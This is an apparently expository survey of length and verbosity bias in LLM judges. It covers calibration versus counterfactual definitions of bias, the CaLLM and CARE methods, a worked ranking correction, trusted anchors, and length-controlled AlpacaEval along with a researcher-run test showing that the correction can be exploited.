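Researchers use at least two definitions of bias, which treat q differently. Under the counterfactual definition, which Lukassen and colleagues use, a judge is biased if its verdict changes when only the presentation changes. This definition treats q as zero because it counts any response to wording as bias.

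The second definition compares the judge's confidence with people's choices across a group of pairs. A judge is calibrated if, among the pairs where it gives the first answer a 70 percent chance of being better, people choose the first answer 70 percent of the time. *A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies this test separately to groups, such as pairs where the first answer is longer. If the judge's average confidence in the first answer is 80 percent in that group and people choose it 65 percent of the time, the gap is 15 points. The paper divides each group into bands of confidence and defines the bias as the largest gap in any band, so errors in opposite directions cannot cancel out.

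Multicalibration requires the gaps to be small in many groups at once. The paper's method, CaLLM, learns a correction from pairs of answers with known preferences. It uses the judge's stated confidence and a numerical summary of how the two answers differ to find kinds of pairs on which the confidence is consistently wrong, then adjusts the confidence. The evaluator does not have to specify biases in advance, but can supply groups based on length, position and model family.

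The researchers tested the method on five datasets with Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model from Meta, as the judge. To measure the error in a length group, they put the pairs in order of confidence, kept a running total of the differences between preference and confidence, and took the total's range as a percentage of the number of pairs. The table gives the largest error in any length group:

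| Dataset | Pairs | Original judge | CaLLM | CaLLM with groups supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU | 73,900 | 22.5 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| ArenaExpl | 53,800 | 16.2 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| PPE | 10,200 | 16.1 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 13.1 | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| MT-Bench | 709 | 16.2 | 13.5 | 12.3 |

The error fell in every dataset, and agreement with the preferred answers rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points. The improvement was smallest on MT-Bench, which has the fewest pairs to learn from. Random variation also makes up more of the measured error in a small dataset.

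Not all of the original error was verbosity bias. On ArenaExpl, the original judge's error was about 16 for the length, position and model-family groups alike, which suggests the judge was overconfident about everything. On PKU, the error was 22.5 for length and 12.3 for position, which is better evidence of a problem specific to length.

The standard also varied between datasets. PKU's labels record which answer people found more helpful, while RewardBench's record which answer was correct, so a correction learned from one dataset could be wrong for the other. The paper notes that its definition does not show whether length itself influenced the judge.

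### Passing one test and failing the other

Suppose people choose the longer answer in 70 percent of ordinary pairs because it usually contains more facts. A judge that only counts words always gives the longer answer a 70 percent chance. Its confidence matches people's choices whether the first or second answer is longer, so it passes the calibration test for length. But if we pad the shorter answer until it becomes the longer one, the judge's confidence in it rises from 30 to 70 percent and the verdict reverses, so the judge fails the counterfactual test on every pair.

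Dividing the pairs into more groups could reveal this judge's error. If people choose the longer answer only 40 percent of the time when it contains fewer facts, the judge's confidence is 30 points too high for those pairs. The dataset would need enough such pairs to detect the error.

A judge that only counts correct facts gives two renderings of the same content a 50 percent chance each. Rewording an answer never changes the judge's verdict, so it passes the counterfactual test. But if people choose the version with more explanation 65 percent of the time, the judge's confidence in that version is 15 points too low, and it fails the calibration test on a set of such pairs. This is a fault if the judge is supposed to predict what readers prefer, but not if it is supposed to measure factual accuracy.

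Real judges can also do well on one test and badly on the other. Among the typed decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested, D1 had an average gap of 7 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy on a set of preference questions, compared with 25 for Solar Decide. But D1 did worse on the bias tests, where it reacted wrongly to 11.7 prompts per 100 beyond chance, compared with 7.8 for Solar Decide. The bias figures cover many kinds of bias, and the confidence gaps were calculated over all pairs together rather than separately for each length group.

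For example, Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's verdicts with human labels on LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 pairs. On the ordinary pairs, the model chose the longer answer 55 percent of the time, and the human labels marked it as better 56 percent of the time. On one set of pairs designed to make the worse answer superficially attractive, the model chose the longer answer 40 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for the human labels. An evaluator who checked only the ordinary pairs would have found no excess preference for length, although the same model always chose the elaborated version when the content was equal.

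## Using the estimate, and what to do when answers cannot be re-rendered

After estimating c from paired renderings, an evaluator can use it to correct the scores of other answers, including ones that exist in only one version. This works only if the judge responds to verbosity in those answers as it did in the pairs.

### Correcting a ranking step by step

The procedure has five steps:

1. Take a sample of contents from the task itself, write a terse and a verbose rendering of each, and check that both make the same statements.
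2. Show every pair to the judge in both orders, using the same prompt as for the ranking.
3. Estimate c, κ and the standard error of c, grouping the verdicts by content.
4. Collect verdicts on the new answers, fit their apparent qualities φ with a position term in the model, and subtract cx from each.
5. Compare the rankings before and after the correction with some trusted labels.

Suppose the evaluator makes 200 pairs, and the verbose rendering wins 160 times when it comes first and 130 times when it comes second. Its log-odds of winning are ln(160/40) = 1.39 in the first order and ln(130/70) = 0.62 in the second. Their average gives c = 1.00, and half their difference gives κ = 0.38. If the verdicts are independent, the standard error of c is 0.12 and the 95 percent interval is 0.78 to 1.23. A strong correlation between the two verdicts on each pair could raise the standard error to about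 0.16.

The judge then compares five new answers, each with one rendering:

| Answer | Rendering | Apparent quality φ | Corrected, φ − cx |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | verbose | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Q | terse | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| R | verbose | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| S | terse | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| T | verbose | 0.9 | −0.1 |

The order changes from P, R, Q, T, S to Q, P, R, S, T. An evaluator who wants the best two answers would have kept P and R, but now keeps Q and P.

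Q ranks above P whenever c is more than 0.5, so that change holds across the whole interval for c. R ranks above S only if c is below 1.2, and the interval extends slightly above that. An error in c moves all the verbose answers up or down together, so it cannot affect the order among them. The errors in the apparent qualities will often be larger than the error in c. If the gap in φ between a terse and a verbose answer has a standard error of 0.3, the error in c raises that standard error only to 0.32.

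Fixing c at its paired estimate is safer than using that estimate as a prior and refitting c to the new answers. Suppose the verbose answers are better by 0.8 on average and the evaluator gives c a prior with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.12. With λ = 1 and half the answers verbose, the new estimate would be 1.08 for 30 answers and 1.42 for 300. The estimate rises because the prior on quality still causes the fit to attribute the average difference between verbose and terse answers to bias, and this effect grows with the number of answers.

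### When the estimate carries over

The correction assumes that c is the same for the new contents as for the paired ones. Xu and colleagues did not test this by applying a paired estimate to new answers. The nearest evidence is their prior-based estimates for Llama-3.1-8B on two topics. The estimate for Python and algorithms is 1.74, but the paper gives two values for the Moon, 1.78 in the main results and 0.99 in the passage that compares the topics, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. A new topic, prompt or judge version is a good reason to collect new pairs.

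Verbosity in the new answers must also affect the judge the way it did in the pairs. If the verbose renderings had an elaborating clause after every statement, x = 1 describes an answer written that way throughout. An ordinary answer may have only two such clauses in ten sentences, or may have padding instead of elaboration. The evaluator could set x to the share of statements with a clause, and test this scale with a third rendering that has half the clauses. If c = 1.0, this rendering should beat the terse one with log-odds of 0.5. If the log-odds are 0.9 instead, most of the effect comes from the first half of the clauses, and subtracting 0.5 would leave a bias of 0.4.

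If the judge's true coefficient for the five new answers were 0.4 instead of 1.0, the correction would put the verbose answers 0.6 too low. P's quality would be 1.7, slightly above Q's 1.6, so the uncorrected ranking would have had the right winner.

Labels can reveal such an error, but only on pairs that the correction reverses. In the example, it reverses three of the ten pairs (P and Q, R and Q, and S and T). The original and corrected rankings agree on the other seven, so labels for those pairs cannot favour either ranking. Asking people about reversed pairs is therefore efficient. By chance alone, the corrected order would match at least nine of ten independent labels on such pairs only about 1 percent of the time.

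### Trusted anchors

An evaluator without paired renderings can still use trusted anchors to check whether the prior-based correction helps. Xu and colleagues propose getting a small set of anchors from people or a strong judge, and applying the correction only if the corrected model agrees with the anchors at least as well as the naive model does. If verbose answers really are better, the corrected model should agree less often, and the evaluator leaves the scores uncorrected.

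The researchers tested this rule on five judges and 60 pools. They drew 100 sets of anchors for each pool, which makes 6,000 decisions for each number of anchors. A false enable is a decision to apply the correction where verbosity is a legitimate sign of quality. The enable rate and recall in the table are for pools where verbosity is unrelated to quality, so the correction should be on:

| Anchors | Enable rate | Recall with the rule | False enables in 6,000 decisions | Upper bound on pools with a false enable |
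|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 0.67 | 2 | 11.5% |
| 10 | 34% | 0.70 | 0 | 6.0% |
| 20 | 49% | 0.73 | 0 | 6.0% |
| 40 | 59% | 0.76 | 0 | 6.0% |
| 60 | 51% | 0.74 | 0 | 6.0% |

The bound is much weaker than "none in 6,000" suggests, because the 100 decisions for each pool use the same answers and verdicts. Xu and colleagues therefore count each pool as one observation. If false enables occurred in 6 percent of pools, a sample of 60 pools would contain none about 2.4 percent of the time.

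The rule is cautious and gives up much of the possible gain. Always correcting these pools would raise recall from about 0.61 to 0.85, and with 40 anchors the rule achieves roughly 60 percent of that improvement. As written, the rule should apply the correction whenever the two models tie, which would be common with five anchors, but the enable rate of 22 percent suggests that the tested version was stricter. Choosing anchors from the pairs that the two models rank differently would probably make each label more useful.

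Forty anchors from a strong judge cost about $0.14, ten times as much as the cheap judge's own verdicts on a pool. If 100 pools share one decision, the total falls to about 1.5 cents per pool, compared with 28 cents for having GPT-5.1 judge each one. Xu and colleagues compare these costs at recalls of 0.89 and 0.93, but the 0.89 comes from GPT-4o-mini with the correction on, and the rule would often leave the correction off. Sharing a decision also assumes that verbosity and quality are similarly related in every pool.

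A strong judge is a risky source of anchors if it has the same bias as the cheap one. Its labels would then favour the uncorrected ranking, and the rule would preserve the bias. Human labels cost more, but they are safer if people judge something definite, such as which answer has fewer errors.

### Fitting the correction to human labels

With enough labels, an evaluator can fit the whole correction to them. Xu and colleagues did this with the LLMBar benchmark, which has 419 labelled pairs. They had GPT-4o-mini judge each pair in both orders, then used a logistic regression to predict the human label from the judge's average preference and the differences in word count and markdown formatting. They repeatedly fitted the regression to four-fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest.

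| Subset | Agreement with labels, judge alone | Agreement, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbor (adversarial) | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Manual (adversarial) | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Natural | 0.94 | 0.93 |

In the adversarial subsets, the worse answer is superficially attractive. The gain on Neighbor is large, but it may mostly reflect how the benchmark's creators built this subset. The labels favour the longer answer in only 13 percent of its pairs, so a program that always chose the shorter answer would agree with about 87 percent of the labels. On the Natural pairs, where the longer answer is better 56 percent of the time, the same program would do worse than guessing.

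The length coefficient in such a regression combines the judge's bias with the relationship between length and quality in the labelled pairs. It can improve predictions for similar pairs, but it may mislead on a dataset where that relationship differs. The same is true of multicalibration, which also learns its correction from labels.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tried to correct the popular benchmark AlpacaEval for length without human labels or rewritten answers. In AlpacaEval, each chatbot answers 805 instructions, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that each answer is better than a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo. The average of these probabilities is the chatbot's win rate. The paper reports that GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9 percent when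 it was asked to be concise and 64.3 percent when it was asked for as much detail as possible.

Their correction fits this model, with the symbols adapted to match those used above:

log-odds that model m beats baseline b on instruction i = θ_m − θ_b + c_m tanh((L_m − L_b) / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_i.

Here θ is the overall quality of a model, L is the length of its answer, and s is the standard deviation of the difference in length. Tanh levels off at −1 and 1, so each additional word matters less. The last term allows for the difficulty of the instruction, γ_i, which may affect the two models differently. After the fit, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all 805 instructions. This estimates the win rate the model would have if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

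The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3 percent to 41.9–51.6 percent. It also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by user votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. Those users may also favour longer answers, so this agreement does not show that the correction removed all of the bias.

As in the model of Katoch and colleagues, the data can determine c_m because a chatbot's answers share one quality parameter but vary in length. But if a chatbot writes more when it knows more, c_m will include some of the difference in quality. The method also fits a separate c_m for each chatbot, although the same judge evaluates them all. If c_m measured only the judge's bias, one value should roughly fit every chatbot.

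Claude 2.1's corrected score was 18.2 percent with the concise prompt and 30.3 percent with the detailed one. The difference could come from remaining length bias or from the value of the extra information, and the benchmark cannot separate the two.

#### Manipulation and missing lengths

Dubois and colleagues also tested a way to exploit the correction. They cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The truncated answers lost, but the regression attributed the losses to their length and predicted that the model would do well with longer answers. The correction raised the win rate of the altered set from 3.7 percent to 25.9 percent.

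To limit this, the researchers added a weak penalty on c_m, so that the model's overall quality explains as much of a poor result as possible before length does. The corrected rate fell to 12.2 percent, still more than three times the ordinary rate. Unaltered GPT-4 scored at least 30 percent, so this attack would not have improved GPT-4's position. But it shows that the correction can give a model credit for answers it never wrote.

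*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, by D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), raises a related objection. Estimating the effect of length for a model requires both short and long answers from that model, and AlpacaEval does not check that it has them. In causal inference, this requirement is called positivity.

When a model fails the requirement because its answers are always two or three standard deviations longer than the baseline's, the tanh term stays between 0.96 and 1. The length term is then almost constant, so the verdicts determine little more than the sum θ_m + c_m. The penalty on c_m assigns most of this sum to quality, so a verbose model may keep the advantage that the correction was supposed to remove.

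D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect that this inflated one of their results. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on answers from a stronger model, which made its answers 1,883 characters longer on average. Its length-controlled score rose by 7.0 points, while its best gains on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a test with known answers, were 2.5 and 5.1 points. This gap is weak evidence of inflation, because the scales differ and another of their models gained 7.6 points with answers only 386 characters longer. They suggest prompting such a model for shorter or longer answers, which would supply the missing lengths but might also change the content.

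*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) also said it was not yet clear whether models could still exploit the corrected score. Its own solution was to state a word limit in each instruction.

### Making answers the same length

A word limit deals with length before the judge sees the answers. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* set the limit for each AlpacaEval instruction to the length of the shortest answer from three strong models. Answers over the limit lost automatically, and a judge compared the rest with that shortest answer.

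The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit 49.3 percent of the time, which held its overall win rate to 29.2 percent, although it won about 58 percent of the comparisons in which it obeyed the limit. Llama-3-70B exceeded the limit only 10.2 percent of the time and had a higher overall win rate of 38.5 percent, but it won only about 43 percent of the comparisons in which it obeyed. The score therefore depends heavily on whether a model obeys the limit, as well as on quality. A judge can still favour the longer of two answers when both are within the limit.

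Zarei and colleagues brought their summaries much closer together in length. Each summary had to be within 10 percent of its target, a tenth of the article's length. First drafts met this requirement 7 to 60 percent of the time, depending on the model. A program then counted the words, reported how far off the draft was, and prompted the model for another, up to 100 times. Only 4 of the 800 final summaries missed the range.

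The redrafting cut the average difference in length between winner and loser to about one word. The longer summary's share of wins fell from 74 to 57 percent, or from 1.05 to 0.28 in log-odds. If x is word count, making two answers equally long sets x_a − x_b to zero, so the bias term disappears and the evaluator doesn't need to know c.

Summaries of equal length can still differ in content. One 40-word summary might state six facts, while another states three and uses the remaining words to elaborate. If the judge prefers the second, it may be responding to the elaboration or to the choice of facts. A strict limit can also turn a difference in style into a difference in content, because a wordy writer has to leave out more. Comparing summaries under a length limit is a fair test of who can write the most useful short summary, but it does not measure the judge's response to wording.

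Differences in content seem to have been the hardest for the judges to assess. In a later test, Zarei and colleagues had them compare the equal-length summaries on separate criteria, with ties allowed. Swapping the order of the summaries changed a median of 42.7 percent of results for informativeness, but only 4.0 percent for fluency. The study has no human labels, so it cannot show whether equalising length made the verdicts more accurate.

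### Inferring quality from several judges

Another approach is to compare the scores of many judges. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that hidden factors influence these scores. One factor is quality, and the others are confounders, such as verbosity, that affect several judges at once. The method uses how judges' scores rise and fall together to separate direct links between particular judges from a few factors that many judges share. It also estimates loadings, which measure how strongly each judge responds to each factor.

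We cannot tell from the scores which factor is quality. In a simplified example, quality q and verbosity v are independent, each with variance 1. The first judge's score is 2q + v and the second's is q + 2v. Both scores have variance 5, and their covariance is 4. If we swap the labels "quality" and "verbosity", these numbers stay the same.

The simpler version of the method, CARE-SVD, resolves this by assuming that quality causes the strongest shared variation. In the example, however, the strongest shared variation is in the sum of the two scores, 3q + 3v. Treating this sum as quality would reward verbosity as much as quality itself.

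The proof behind CARE-SVD excludes such cases because it assumes that the factors are independent and their loadings are perpendicular. Two sets of loadings are perpendicular if multiplying them judge by judge and adding the results gives zero. Here the loadings are (2, 1) for quality and (1, 2) for verbosity, which give 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. If every judge rewards both quality and verbosity, all the loadings are positive, so the sum cannot be zero and the assumption fails. Averaging the judges also helps least when they all favor verbosity.

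When quality may not be the strongest factor, Zhao and colleagues suggest choosing either the factor that agrees best with a small set of human ratings or the one to which competent judges respond about equally. A verbosity bias shared by all the judges could also meet the second criterion, so using human ratings is safer.

The researchers tested CARE on 12 datasets with 11 to 20 small judges, none larger than 14 billion parameters. On the six datasets with numerical scores, CARE-SVD had a lower error than every other method they tried, including averaging. The results were less consistent on the five datasets of preferences between two answers. The table gives the share of labels that each method matched:

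| Dataset | Simple average | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.551 | 0.580 | 0.564 |
| PKU-Better | 0.726 | 0.691 | 0.779 |
| PKU-Safer | 0.717 | 0.690 | 0.731 |
| SHP | 0.634 | 0.543 | 0.695 |
| Summarize | 0.683 | 0.695 | 0.814 |

CARE-SVD did worse than averaging on three of the five. CARE-Tensor, which did better on all of them, divides the judges into three groups and studies how the groups' scores vary together. This identifies the hidden states more fully, but CARE-Tensor still relies on the strongest shared factor, or on labels, to decide which states represent high quality. The researchers also set aside 15 percent of the data to choose the best-performing settings, so the reported results depend partly on labels.

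Some of the factors that CARE treated as confounders correlated with length. On a dataset of peer reviews, one had a correlation of 0.49, while on PKU-Safer the correlation was only 0.12. A factor that correlates with length is not necessarily a bias, since length may also correlate with quality.

Same-content pairs would be a more direct check. If the judges score terse and verbose renderings of the same content, the quality factor should stay about the same and the verbosity factor should change. Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test with two other features, scoring answers on a scale from 1 to 10 before and after adding either a fake citation or emojis and decorative formatting. The emojis and formatting changed CARE-SVD's combined score by an average of 0.38 points, compared with 0.51 for the simple average of the judges. The fake citation changed the two scores by 0.23 and 0.33 points,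 respectively.
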